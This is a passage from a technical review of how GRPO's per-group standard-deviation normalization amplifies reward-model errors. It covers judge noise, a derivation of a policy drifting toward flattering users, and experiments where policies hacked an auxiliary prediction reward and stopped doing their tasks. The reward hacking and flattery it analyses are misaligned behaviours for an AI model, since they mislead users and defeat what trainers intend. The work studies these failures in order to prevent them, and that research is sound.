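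*Discretizing Reward Models* applied this margin test and two measures of its own to four popular reward models. It counted a correct answer as ahead of an incorrect one only if it scored higher by more than 10% of the spread of scores for that question, and counted two equally good answers as tied if their scores differed by no more than that amount.

| Reward model | Correct answer ahead of incorrect one | Equally good answers tied | Margin test passed |
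|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 52.0% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 46.1% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 20.6% |

These reward models separated correct from incorrect answers almost perfectly, but they gave noticeably different scores to more than half of the pairs of equally good answers. Reliability therefore depends on the group of answers being scored as well as on the reward model. It can be high while a policy gives both right and wrong answers to a prompt, then drop sharply once all its answers are right.

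Some of the errors were very large. One prompt asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers, because Djokovic won the men's singles and Farah the men's doubles, but Skywork V1 scored them −1.3 and −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, at −18.8, slightly above Farah. Some readers might find a singles champion the more natural answer, but that hardly justifies a gap of 18, which implies a near-certain preference under the Bradley–Terry model.

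A wide spread in scores therefore doesn't guarantee that the differences are reliable. If a group contained only correct answers to the Wimbledon question, their scores would not be nearly tied, and centred advantages would push the policy strongly towards Djokovic. Leaving out the step of dividing by the standard deviation does not correct errors this large.

### Repeated scoring and rewording

A trained reward model gives the same text the same score unless the numerical conditions change, so repeated scoring reveals very little of its error. Some developers instead prompt a general language model to act as a judge. These judges often sample their answers at random, so scoring the same text several times makes it easy to measure how much their scores vary between runs.

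Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models score pairs of answers to 29 questions on a 10-point scale, 50 times per answer. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60. The average scores of the two answers to a question differed by 0.19 for one model and 0.36 for the other. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.60, scoring each answer once would reverse the order of the model's average scores 41% of the time at a gap of 0.19 and 34% at a gap of 0.36. The order of the average scores may itself differ from people's judgments.

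Yagubyan reports reliabilities of 0.58 and 0.77 for these scores, but those figures include differences between answers to different questions, so they are weak evidence of reliability within a group. The experiment also used pairs in which both answers were good, and a typical group may contain larger differences.

When the judges compared two answers directly, 13.6% of their verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. Turning off random sampling reduced the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other, so much of the variation was random noise that a trainer could remove or average out. But even after 50 comparisons each, the two judges' majority verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 questions, and more repetitions would not resolve a lasting disagreement between them.

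Zheng and colleagues measured scoring errors that don't show up when a model scores the same text repeatedly. They produced 55 versions of each of 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people, changing the wording, layout or order but not the facts. Three language models then scored every version from 1 to 10 with random sampling turned off, and also scored each original plan five times. For medium- and high-quality plans involving eight travellers, the score variance was 0.42 across exact repeats and 1.10 across versions.

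One of the judges, Gemini-3-Flash, gave the same text the same score every time, but changing only the order in which a plan discussed the travellers raised one of its scores from 3.5 to 5.5. A developer who tested this judge by scoring the same text repeatedly would wrongly conclude that t was zero.

If people would rate all versions of a plan equally, as the team assumes, then those versions form a group with no true differences. Their scores still had a standard deviation of about one point. This supports the idea, at least for prompted judges, that error persists even when quality doesn't differ. It also shows that scores in such a group need not be nearly tied.

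The size of the error varied widely. For low-quality plans with eight travellers, the variance across versions was only 0.25, probably because the scores were already close to the bottom of the scale. The error also depended on the scoring method. With Gemini-3-Flash and the better plans for eight travellers, the variance was 1.57 for a single overall score, 0.82 for a rubric with fixed weights and 2.22 for a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A shrinkage rule that used one value of t for all prompts would be wrong for many of them.

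### A reward model that helped on only some prompts

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, examined how the reward model's reliability varies between prompts in a shopping recommender at the online retailer JD.com. The policy proposes products a customer might choose next. The reward model, a ranking model trained on clicks and purchases, scores these proposals. The company's logs show which product each customer chose, so the team could check whether the scores were helpful.

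For each customer, the team ranked 50 candidate products by the policy's probabilities, then reranked them by reward-model score. On average, reranking moved the product that the customer chose up by only 0.48 places. With 128 candidates, it moved the product down by 0.28 places. But in the 42% of cases where the policy had placed the chosen product outside the top third of 50 candidates, reranking moved it up by 11.4 places. The gain was 23.2 places in the 12% of cases where the reward model also ranked the chosen product near the top and products suggested for other customers near the bottom.

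The way the team selected these cases exaggerates the gains. In the hard cases, the policy had placed the chosen product at position 30 on average. A random shuffle of 50 products would put it at about position 25, which accounts for around 5 of the 11.4 places gained. The further condition keeps only cases where the reward model ranked the product highly, so much of the larger gain comes from the selection itself. The figures also imply that in the remaining 58% of cases, where the policy already ranked the product well, the reward model moved it down by about 7.5 places.

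Xu and colleagues attribute the poor results in easy cases to tightly clustered scores, which they say let noise dominate the advantages. They don't report the spread of the scores, and both of their conditions use ranks. The experiment supports the claim that a reward model's usefulness varies between prompts more strongly than the claim that a small spread identifies the prompts where it fails.

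The team then built the two conditions into a training method called AdaGRPO. It always trains on the customers' actual choices, but adds the GRPO update only when the case is hard for the policy and the reward model passes the ranking check. After training, the chosen product appeared among the top ten recommendations in 11.63% of test cases, compared with 11.06% when the GRPO update was added for every case. Selecting cases by difficulty alone gave 11.48%, so the check on the reward model accounted for only about a quarter of the improvement. That check also requires a known correct answer for every prompt, which open-ended conversations do not have.

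## How amplified errors can lead to reward exploitation

A policy learns from thousands of groups, so the damage from scoring errors depends on how they add up across groups. Noise that is independent between groups pushes the policy in random directions, and these pushes mostly cancel, while a fixed error always pushes it the same way. After n updates, random pushes have typically moved the policy √n times the length of a single push, while constant pushes have moved it n times the length of a single push. A constant push one-twentieth as strong as the random one therefore has the larger total effect after more than 400 updates.

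When a prompt's responses receive nearly equal scores, dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the score differences used in training, including those caused by reward-model errors. Even a small error can therefore steer the policy towards whatever the reward model consistently overrates.

### Random rewards

Researchers can isolate fresh noise by replacing the reward with random numbers. All policies are then equally good, so the true gradient is zero. By symmetry, every response in a group has the same expected advantage, and since a group's advantages add up to zero, that expected advantage is zero. The division doesn't change this, at least for the first gradient step on a batch, so it gives the random rewards no preferred direction, but it does give them full-sized advantages, however small the random numbers are.

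Oertell, Zhan and colleagues followed up a 2025 report that GRPO with random rewards had improved some models' mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the MATH problem set with four algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat under random rewards and rose only under correct ones with RLOO, which subtracts the mean score of the other responses without dividing by the standard deviation, and with REBEL, which fits differences in reward by regression. GRPO and PPO changed accuracy considerably under random rewards. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

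The team blames shortcuts such as clipping and normalization, without separating their effects. Clipping seems more likely to cause any consistent drift, because PPO drifted without a group division and the symmetry argument rules out a bias from that division on the first step. Opposite movements on different seeds could also come from large random steps without any bias. In a simpler test, the team trained a policy to choose between two actions with the same average reward. The policy came to favour whichever action was more likely at the start when trained with GRPO, but not when trained with the plain policy gradient.

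In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) deliberately added independent, zero-mean random noise to each reward before computing z-scored advantages as usual. Their rewards came from rules, such as whether an answer was correct, and took only a few values. In ordinary GRPO runs, they saw the gradient almost vanish when most rewards were identical and sometimes spike when the policy began to solve a problem. They report that adding noise matched ordinary GRPO's performance with about 10% of the training steps, and performed 4% better after a similar number of steps.

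When all the rewards in a group are equal, the noise ReDit adds is the only source of spread, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns it into full-sized advantages. ReDit therefore makes random updates from prompts that would otherwise produce none. The noise has little effect in groups with real differences. For example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 accounts for 1% of the score variance in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers.

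Wei and colleagues suggest that the noise encourages exploration. They also cite a theorem from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, which proves that training is slow when a reward varies little across the policy's responses. But the theorem doesn't explain the faster training, because it concerns a fixed reward function, and fresh random numbers raise the measured variance without adding information about which response is better. The experiments suggest that a policy can still learn despite fresh noise when a reliable checker provides the direction for learning, but they offer little evidence about errors that recur.

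### When random outcomes bias the update

The symmetry argument fails when the noise affects some responses differently from others. An error that averages out in the raw scores may then leave a bias after the division.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports such a bias in models that predict the probability of an uncertain event. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This reward is meant to encourage honest predictions, because a model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability.

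Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and half of a group's responses predict 80% while the other half predict 90%. Every response in the group is rewarded based on the same single outcome, which is whether the event happens.

| | Event happens (80% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for predicting 90% minus reward for predicting 80% | +0.118 | −0.693 | −0.044 |
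| Z-scored advantage of predicting 90% | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

On average, the raw reward is higher for the correct prediction of 80%, because the rare penalty for overconfidence is almost six times as large as the frequent gain. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the penalty and the gain equal in size. The gain then outweighs the penalty because it occurs more often, so GRPO reinforces the overconfident prediction.

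The bias also reinforces itself. As the policy's predictions become more extreme, the rewards vary more when the event does not happen. GRPO then divides the penalty for overconfidence by a larger standard deviation, which weakens the penalty further.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions with known probabilities. With the division, the policy predicted the highest available probability whenever the true one was above 50%, and the lowest whenever it was below. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict the results of gene-perturbation experiments. The gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy barely changed in either test, because it depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls. In the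 artificial test, changing the clipping threshold made no difference.

These rewards came from real outcomes, so the experiments contain no reward-model error. A similar bias could arise with a prompted judge that usually scores polished answers slightly higher but occasionally detects a serious mistake in one and scores it much lower. Polished answers might then have a higher average z-scored advantage than plainer ones despite a lower average score.

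### A fixed error with two kinds of response

Suppose a reward model slightly overrates answers that open by complimenting the user. A flattering answer scores d higher than a plain one, though people would judge them equally good. Let p be the probability that the policy writes a flattering answer, and assume a very large group of sampled answers.

- The mean score lies pd above the score of a plain answer. The centred advantages are therefore (1 − p)d for flattering answers and −pd for plain ones.
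- The group standard deviation is d√(p(1 − p)).
- Dividing gives z-scored advantages of √((1 − p)/p) for flattering answers and −√(p/(1 − p)) for plain ones.

The gap d has cancelled. To find the effect on the policy, let its only parameter be the log-odds of flattery, logit p = log(p/(1 − p)). The gradient of the log-probability with respect to this parameter is 1 − p for a flattering answer and −p for a plain one. Multiplying by the advantages and averaging over both kinds of answer gives

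centred push = d · p(1 − p)

z-scored push = √(p(1 − p))

When scores are divided by their standard deviation, a gap of 0.03 produces as strong a push towards flattery as a gap of 3, and the push stops only when the scores tie exactly. Without the division, the push is proportional to the gap, so it fades as the scores converge. Both pushes weaken as flattery becomes more common and p approaches 1, but the z-scored one weakens more slowly.

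The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model, which writes flattering answers with probability p_ref. For a penalty of weight b, the pull is b · p(1 − p)(logit p − logit p_ref). Setting push equal to pull gives

centred: logit p − logit p_ref = d/b

z-scored: logit p − logit p_ref = 1/(b√(p(1 − p)))

The table below applies these formulas to a policy that starts at 50% flattery. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. The two time columns leave out the penalty, and the last column uses *DeepSeekMath*'s penalty weight of 0.04.

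| Score gap d | Time from 50% to 99% flattery, centred | Same, z-scored | Final share of flattery with the penalty, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 20 | almost 100% |
| 0.3 | 361 | 20 | 99.9% |
| 0.03 | 3,606 | 20 | 68% |
| 0.003 | 36,060 | 20 | 52% |

Centring gives little protection against a large reward-model error. When the error is small, centring slows the spread of flattery enough that training may end before flattery takes over, and it allows a weak penalty to hold flattery to a modest share of the policy's responses.

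With z-scored advantages and the same penalty, the policy never settles between 50% and 100%. For p_ref = 0.5, the balance condition becomes

logit p · √(p(1 − p)) = 1/b

The left side reaches its highest value, 0.663, at p = 0.917, so a balance exists only if b is at least 1/0.663, or about 1.5. If b is smaller, the push exceeds the pull at every value of p, and the policy moves towards flattering every user. With b = 2, the policy would settle at 76%.

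This derivation assumes that the trainer adds no constant to the denominator, treats the standard deviation as a fixed number when computing the gradient, and doesn't clip. A typical constant of 0.000001 would make no practical difference at a gap of 0.03.

With finite groups, the penalty can in principle balance the push toward flattery, because when almost every answer is flattering, most groups contain no plain answer for comparison and produce no push. This balance occurs once the log-odds of a flattering answer have risen by about √(G − 1)/b. For groups of eight and b = 0.04, that is a rise of 66, which leaves a plain answer with a probability of around 10⁻²⁹, so the policy would have stopped writing plain answers long before reaching the balance.

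Whether a balance exists also depends on the form of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the KL divergence with a formula whose gradient, in this example, is p − p_ref. With this formula, a balance always exists. For a gap of 0.03, it falls at 99.96% flattery with the division and 67% without it, so the two methods still differ.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the same balance for right-or-wrong rewards by a different route. In that analysis, each round of training finds the policy that best trades z-scored rewards against the KL penalty, then recomputes the advantages and repeats. The rounds stop changing the policy when

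logit p − logit p_ref = 1/(b√(p(1 − p) + ε))

Here p is the probability of a correct answer and ε is a small constant. Setting ε to zero gives the equation for flattery. Mroueh proves that the success probability at any such resting point is higher than the reference model's, and calls this amplifying success. The proof requires only that one kind of response receives a higher reward. If that reward comes from a scoring error, training amplifies the error in the same way.

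Mroueh also tested the theory by training a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics problems, with a penalty weight of 0.1. The average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. According to the equation, the success rate should settle at almost 100% for any question the model could sometimes solve at the start. The rate reached that level quickly on some questions but oscillated on others. The equation describes where the updates eventually lead, and a run of limited length can end far short of that point.

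### Why small errors gain influence as answers improve

Most groups also contain real differences in quality, which can outweigh a small error. Suppose good answers score 3 higher than bad ones, flattery still adds 0.03, and the two occur independently. In a group with both good and bad answers, the quality difference accounts for nearly all the spread in scores, so flattery has little effect on the advantages even after normalization. If every answer in the group is good, only flattery separates the scores, so it determines all the advantages.

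The next table gives the average push towards flattery for groups of eight when half of the policy's answers are flattering.

| Share of good answers | Groups with no difference in quality | Push, centred | Push, z-scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.007 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.007 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.007 | 0.46 |

Early in training, z-scoring and centring push the policy towards flattery about equally. By the time 90% of answers are good, z-scoring pushes almost 30 times as hard as centring. A policy trained with GRPO could therefore improve for a while and then start to exploit an error that had been in the reward model all along.

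The example exaggerates the change by giving quality only two levels. Good answers normally differ in quality too, and those differences would reduce flattery's influence on the advantages. But the table roughly matches the results in *Discretizing Reward Models*, where scoring errors remained large among equally good answers.

### The Dark Room experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides the clearest experimental evidence for this mechanism. The title refers to an old puzzle about why agents that try to avoid surprise don't sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

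Wang trained Qwen3 language models to complete household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Each attempt lasted at most 50 steps and earned 10 points for success or 0 for failure. Such rare rewards make learning slow, so developers often add smaller rewards along the way. Here, the model also had to predict features of its next observation, such as its location and which objects it would see. A program checked each prediction, and the model earned 0.1 times the change in accuracy since the previous step. These changes largely cancel over an attempt, so the prediction reward could add or subtract at most 0.1 points in total, one-hundredth of the reward for success.

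GRPO sampled four attempts at each task. The software pooled all the steps from those attempts, up to 200, and z-scored them as one group. If all four attempts failed, every step had the same task reward, so the steps' rewards differed only through the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarged these small differences to advantages of 5 to 9.

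Every model then got worse at its tasks until it stopped succeeding. The 1.7-billion-parameter model first reached a success rate of zero at training step 30, the 8-billion at step 65 and the 4-billion at step 85. By the end, the policies predicted their next observation perfectly but used all 50 steps of each attempt without completing anything. Wang replayed a collapsed version of the smallest model and found that it visited an average of 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy policy of the same size. It repeated its previous action 93% of the time, up from 21%.

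The collapse reinforced itself. Rewarding predictability made the policy explore less, so it failed more often. More groups then consisted entirely of failed attempts, and the prediction reward had the most influence in those groups. Their share rose to 100% in the two runs where Wang logged it.

Reducing the weight of the prediction reward did not solve the problem, because the division cancelled the weight, just as it cancels d in the flattery example. When Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and final success rates were 1%, 0% and 1%.

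Removing only the division prevented the collapse. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's average results over its last six checks during training, followed by its results on a separate test of 140 tasks.

| Training condition | Success, last six checks | Success, 140 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Division, no prediction reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Division and prediction reward | 1.0% | 0.7% |
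| Prediction reward, no division | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| Neither | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Division and prediction reward, all-failure groups left out | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Division and a random reward of the same variance | 23.4% | not tested |

The prediction reward neither helped nor hurt without the division. Leaving out groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, but it lowered performance somewhat. When Wang removed the division after a policy had already collapsed, the policy didn't recover in 50 further steps because it no longer had any successes to learn from.

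The last row shows the effect of fresh noise without a signal that the policy can exploit. Wang replaced the prediction reward with random values that had the same variance but that the policy couldn't influence. Success fell by 26 percentage points, but the policy didn't become repetitive or stop succeeding altogether. In *ReDit*, by contrast, fresh noise helped. The experiments used different tasks and amounts of noise, so they don't establish how much noise a policy can tolerate.

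Results with other algorithms point to the same cause. RLOO and PPO, which don't divide by a group's standard deviation, didn't collapse when trained with the prediction reward, and neither did a method that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A method that groups individual steps but still divides by the group's standard deviation did collapse. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the prediction reward cut the success rate from 60.4% to 1.0% with the group division, and removing that division brought the rate back to 59.4%.

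Most of these conditions were run only once, and all the models belong to one family. But the main collapse recurred across model sizes, group sizes and two environments, and the effect is far too large to come from ordinary variation between runs. Wang also registered predictions before the runs finished, and some were wrong, including one that the largest model would collapse last.

The prediction reward came from a program rather than a preference model. The program measured accuracy correctly, but accurate predictions are a poor guide to success at the task. The reward resembles a fixed error in that it kept rewarding the same unhelpful behaviour. The groups were also unusually favourable to amplification, since failed attempts had exactly equal task rewards. The experiments establish that the division can make a tiny, exploitable reward cause a collapse, but not how often reward-model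 errors have this effect.

Small differences can also be worth amplifying. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Over five runs, models trained with ordinary GRPO used the correct format 76.33% of the time. Without the division, that figure was 0%, although average accuracy on the tool calls fell by less than one percentage point. The division gives any weak signal more influence on training, whether or not a developer wants the policy to follow it.

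### Overoptimization with and without the division

Reward exploitation is much older than GRPO. When Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization in 2022, they trained with PPO, which has no group division. They found that the gold score during reinforcement learning roughly followed

D(α − β log D)

where D is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. This curve peaks at log D = α/β − 1. According to *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the peak depends on the size of the reward model, the weight of the KL penalty and the amount of preference data.

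More recently, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found reward hacking even with Dr. GRPO, a variant that centres the advantages but leaves out the division. They trained policies on summarization and general instructions and measured their quality with a gold score. They assume that the cause is often an advantage with the wrong sign. Giving less weight to responses whose advantage signs were easy to flip reduced the problem in most of their tests.

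Dividing by a positive number can't change a sign, so on this account the original error comes from the reward model, and the division only gives that error more weight in groups with nearly tied scores.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) places the amplification of unreliable scores "at the heart of reward hacking". That is too strong as a general explanation, because results from PPO and Dr. GRPO show that exploitation can occur without dividing scores by their per-prompt standard deviation. A more defensible claim is that this division speeds up the exploitation of small errors and makes it harder to contain with a KL penalty.

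Testing that claim would require training two policies on the same reward model, one with the division and one without, and comparing their gold scores at the same distance from the starting policy. The distances need to match because the division changes the size of the updates, and a policy that has moved further would be expected to show more overoptimization anyway. No published study appears to have made this comparison for language models trained on a preference reward model.

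The nearest evidence comes from image generation. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained image generators on automatic rewards, including one for how legibly an image displayed requested text. Ordinary GRPO training raised the text score but produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds. The paper reports that removing the division lessened this reward hacking. The trained reward stayed high, and scores on measures not used in training improved. Those measures are also automatic, so they may share some of the reward's errors, and people might not have preferred the images to the same degree.

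## Training runs with and without the division

The closest test on a language model with a preference reward model comes from DARLING, a method Li, Zhang and colleagues developed to train for quality and diversity together. DARLING uses centred advantages without dividing them by the group standard deviation, and the team tested this choice by training models with and without the division.

### The DARLING ablation

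The team started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The policy wrote 8 responses to each prompt, and Athene-RM-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored them. The team repeated the comparison with three rewards:

- the reward-model score alone
- the score multiplied by the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in no other response in the group
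- the score multiplied by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning, according to a classifier

The third reward without the division is DARLING itself.

GPT-4o then judged the trained models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.0. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4-turbo, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The team also used NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's repeated answers to one prompt differ in meaning.

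| Reward | Division | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 31.92% | 32.61% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| Score alone | yes | 48.74% | 57.01% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Score alone | no | 52.57% | 61.18% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Score × unusual wording | yes | 48.48% | 57.76% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Score × unusual wording | no | 53.82% | 66.46% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
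| Score × different meaning | yes | 51.64% | 62.17% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Score × different meaning | no | 55.15% | 65.34% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Removing the division improved every result except the creative-writing win rate with the third reward, which fell by 0.9 points. The published intervals for that benchmark extend 3 to 4 points to either side, so the fall is compatible with no change. The gains of 7.0 and 6.6 points with the other two rewards are harder to attribute to chance, since the uncertainty in those differences is about 6 and 5 points if the intervals are independent and have the usual 95% coverage.

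Only the first pair of runs tests reward-model scores alone. Multiplying by diversity can spread out the scores in a near-tied group. If the last two responses in group A have the same meaning and the other two are unique, the diversity values are 1, 1, 2/3 and 2/3, and the products are 2.00, 2.01, 1.35 and 1.37. The group standard deviation rises from 0.0187 to 0.32, and nearly all of it comes from diversity. The second and third pairs are therefore weaker evidence of what happens when reward-model scores almost tie.

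The team also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on competition mathematics, with a checker that returned 0 or 1. Here the division made almost no difference. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 23.40% with it and 23.50% without it. The model solved 53.42% of the problems at least once in 128 attempts with the division, and 53.37% without it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to noise. They argue that the division amplifies errors in the reward model's scores, while the checker's rewards contain no errors to amplify. But the mathematics result would be unsurprising even with an unreliable checker, because with 0/1 rewards in groups of eight, the division can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5. Continuous scores set no such limit. The two experiments also used different base models, data and KL penalties. The contrast fits the noise explanation, but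 it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the division reweights chat prompts much more than mathematics prompts.

### What else changed with the division

Removing the division changes the balance between prompts, the overall size of the updates, and the strength of the rewards relative to the KL penalty. A fair comparison would therefore tune the learning rate separately for each version. Li, Zhang and colleagues list a single learning rate, 0.000001, for all the chat runs and do not report retuning it.

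Adam would cancel most of the effect of a constant change in update size, but not the change relative to the KL penalty. That penalty was probably too weak to matter much, though, because its coefficient was 0.001, one-fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*. In the earlier flattery example with a score gap of 0.03, the weaker penalty would let a policy trained on centred advantages settle at 98% flattery instead of 67%. Centring may still have slowed the policy's response to small errors in these runs, but the penalty would hardly have stopped that response.

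The team trained one model per method, so the published intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. The three pairs of runs partly make up for this, since removing the division raised the length-controlled win rate in all of them, by 3.8, 5.3 and 3.5 points. If the differences came only from random variation between runs, all three would favour removal one time in eight, and three gains of such similar size would be rarer still. Removing the division therefore probably helped in this setup.

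It is much less clear that removing the division helped by reducing reward exploitation. Judge win rates measure how often GPT-4o picks a run's final answers. Detecting overoptimization would also require scores from the reward model, Athene, to check whether the run with the division reached the same score with worse answers. The ablation includes neither those scores nor their spread within groups. GPT-4o may also share some of Athene's errors, in which case exploiting them would raise the win rate.

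The gap between the raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates is a rough check for one common kind of exploitation, writing longer answers. Before training, the raw win rate was only 0.7 points higher. After training on the score alone, the gap was 8.3 points with the division and 8.6 without it, so length seems to have contributed about equally to the policy's wins in both runs. With the unusual-wording reward, the gap was larger without the division (12.6 points) than with it (9.3).

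The division was also only a small part of why the policy converged on a few kinds of answer. Training on the score alone cut the number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08, and removing the division restored only 0.20 of the 3.20 lost.

The Dark Room runs give firmer evidence of cause and effect because removing only the division prevented a collapse, but their reward came from a program, not a learned reward model. For learned reward models, the DARLING ablation supports the recommendation to drop the division more than it supports the explanation that the division amplifies noise.

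### Group and batch scaling in a recommender

Batch scaling subtracts each group's mean from its scores, then divides all the centred scores by a single standard deviation computed over the whole batch. Groups with a small spread therefore keep small advantages, and the developer still has some control over the overall size of the updates.

In a batch that contains only groups A and B, the shared standard deviation is 1.32, and the top response gets an advantage of 0.02 in group A and 2.27 in group B. Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt, but shifting it changes these advantages. Adding 10 to all of group B's scores would raise the shared standard deviation to 5.16 and cut group B's top advantage to 0.58. Computing the standard deviation from centred scores avoids this problem.

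Li, Jiang and colleagues compared group scaling with batch scaling in their film-recommendation experiments. They trained language models to answer Reddit requests with a ranked list of 20 titles. Several people had usually replied to each request, and they seldom agreed. One reward was the share of repliers who had named a title. This share comes from human votes, not a learned reward model. Like reward-model scores, though, it can differ by amounts small enough to be chance, which 0/1 rewards cannot.

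The policy wrote eight lists per request, and the training method compared the eight titles at each position. If 40 people replied, and one of them named one of the eight titles while nobody named the other seven, the rewards are 0.025 for that title and 0 for the rest. Group scaling gives that title an advantage of about 2.47, almost the same as if all 40 people had named it. This is the maximum for a group of eight in this study, which computes the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of the group size G.

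That single vote is weak evidence. If 5% of all potential repliers would name the title, the share among 40 of them has a standard error of about 0.034, which is larger than the lead of 0.025. Li, Jiang and colleagues show that group scaling produces full-sized advantages when differences are this close to the estimation noise, and that the signs of those advantages depend on who happened to reply. Batch scaling keeps the advantage proportional to the group's spread. The batch standard deviation for this reward was about 0.088 at the start of training, so the title with one vote would get 0.25. A title that all 40 people had named would get 9.9, because batch scaling has no ceiling like the one on z-scored advantages.

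The team then varied the noise directly by rewarding a list according to one randomly drawn replier, or by averaging the reward over two, four or all repliers. The table gives the share of people's suggestions that appeared in the lists of a 2-billion-parameter model. The fixed divisor works like batch scaling but uses the same number in every run.

| Repliers averaged | Fixed divisor | Group standard deviation |
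|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.52% | 24.00% |
| 2 | 24.00% | 24.26% |
| 4 | 24.67% | 24.65% |
| All | 24.86% | 23.68% |

Each reduction in noise improved the recommendations with the fixed divisor. With group scaling, the recommendations stopped improving at four repliers, and averaging over all repliers gave the worst result in that column. This is probably because averaging over more people allows smaller reward differences, which the division then enlarges. The results are averages of two training runs in the first column and three in the second.

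Group scaling did better in other runs from the same study. The runs in the table drew requests in proportion to their number of repliers, so the finest reward differences came up often. When the team drew every request equally often, group scaling with the fully averaged reward reached 22.53% on the test set and batch scaling reached 21.95%, a difference of 0.58 points (95% interval 0.19 to 0.98). The difference was larger, at 0.81 points, for requests with five or more repliers, where amplification should have done the most harm. The difference disappeared when every request counted equally in the test result.

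A likely explanation is that many of the small differences were real. People named 88% of the suggested films only once for a given request, and a film that one person in 40 recommends is still a better guess than one that nobody recommends. Enlarging such a difference can help the policy learn about less popular titles. The division is therefore not necessarily harmful on average when small differences are close to the noise, as long as the better film gets the higher score more often than not.

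Group scaling was less stable, however. On Llama-3.2-3B, training with the averaged reward broke down after about 850 steps. The KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47, and the outputs grew from 150 to more than 400 tokens. With batch scaling, the same model kept improving to at least step 1,500, though the divergence occasionally spiked. These runs did not control list length. After the team added a length control, three group-scaled runs on another model completed training. In one of them the divergence briefly spiked to 392, so the team used an earlier version of that model.

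The comparison has the same weakness as the DARLING ablation. The team took its training settings from an existing method that uses group scaling and didn't retune them for batch scaling, which may have put batch scaling at a disadvantage.

### The division as an adaptive step size

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-developed defence of the division. It starts from a standard result about optimization. A training step follows the slope of the objective at the current point, so a large step overshoots if the slope changes quickly but is safe if it changes slowly. A common rule therefore sets the step size to one divided by the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes.

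Ge and colleagues connect curvature to the spread of the rewards. They consider 0/1 rewards, questions with exactly one correct answer, and a simplified policy whose log-probabilities depend linearly on its parameters before normalization. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p), and they prove that

curvature ≤ constant × p(1 − p)

When the policy almost always or almost never answers a question correctly, the objective for that question is nearly flat, so the policy can take larger steps on it. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer, makes those steps larger.

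The team then compares upper limits on how slowly training can converge. Relative to training without the division, the limit changes by the factor

C = 2.5 × average group standard deviation

where the average covers all questions and training steps. The limit is tighter with the division whenever the average standard deviation is below 0.4. For 0/1 rewards it can't exceed 0.5, and it falls as the policy comes to solve more questions. In the team's runs C ended between 0.28 and 0.47. A tighter limit doesn't guarantee faster training, and the first version of the proof assumes that updates for different questions never interfere with one another. The team found this roughly true early in training and less so later.

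A proxy for curvature correlated with reward variance at 0.41 when the team measured both at the same point in training, but hardly at all when they measured them at different points. The team then tested three divisors by training models on mathematics. The first three columns below come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the last from a 7-billion-parameter model. The ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

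| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 | MATH, levels 1–5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
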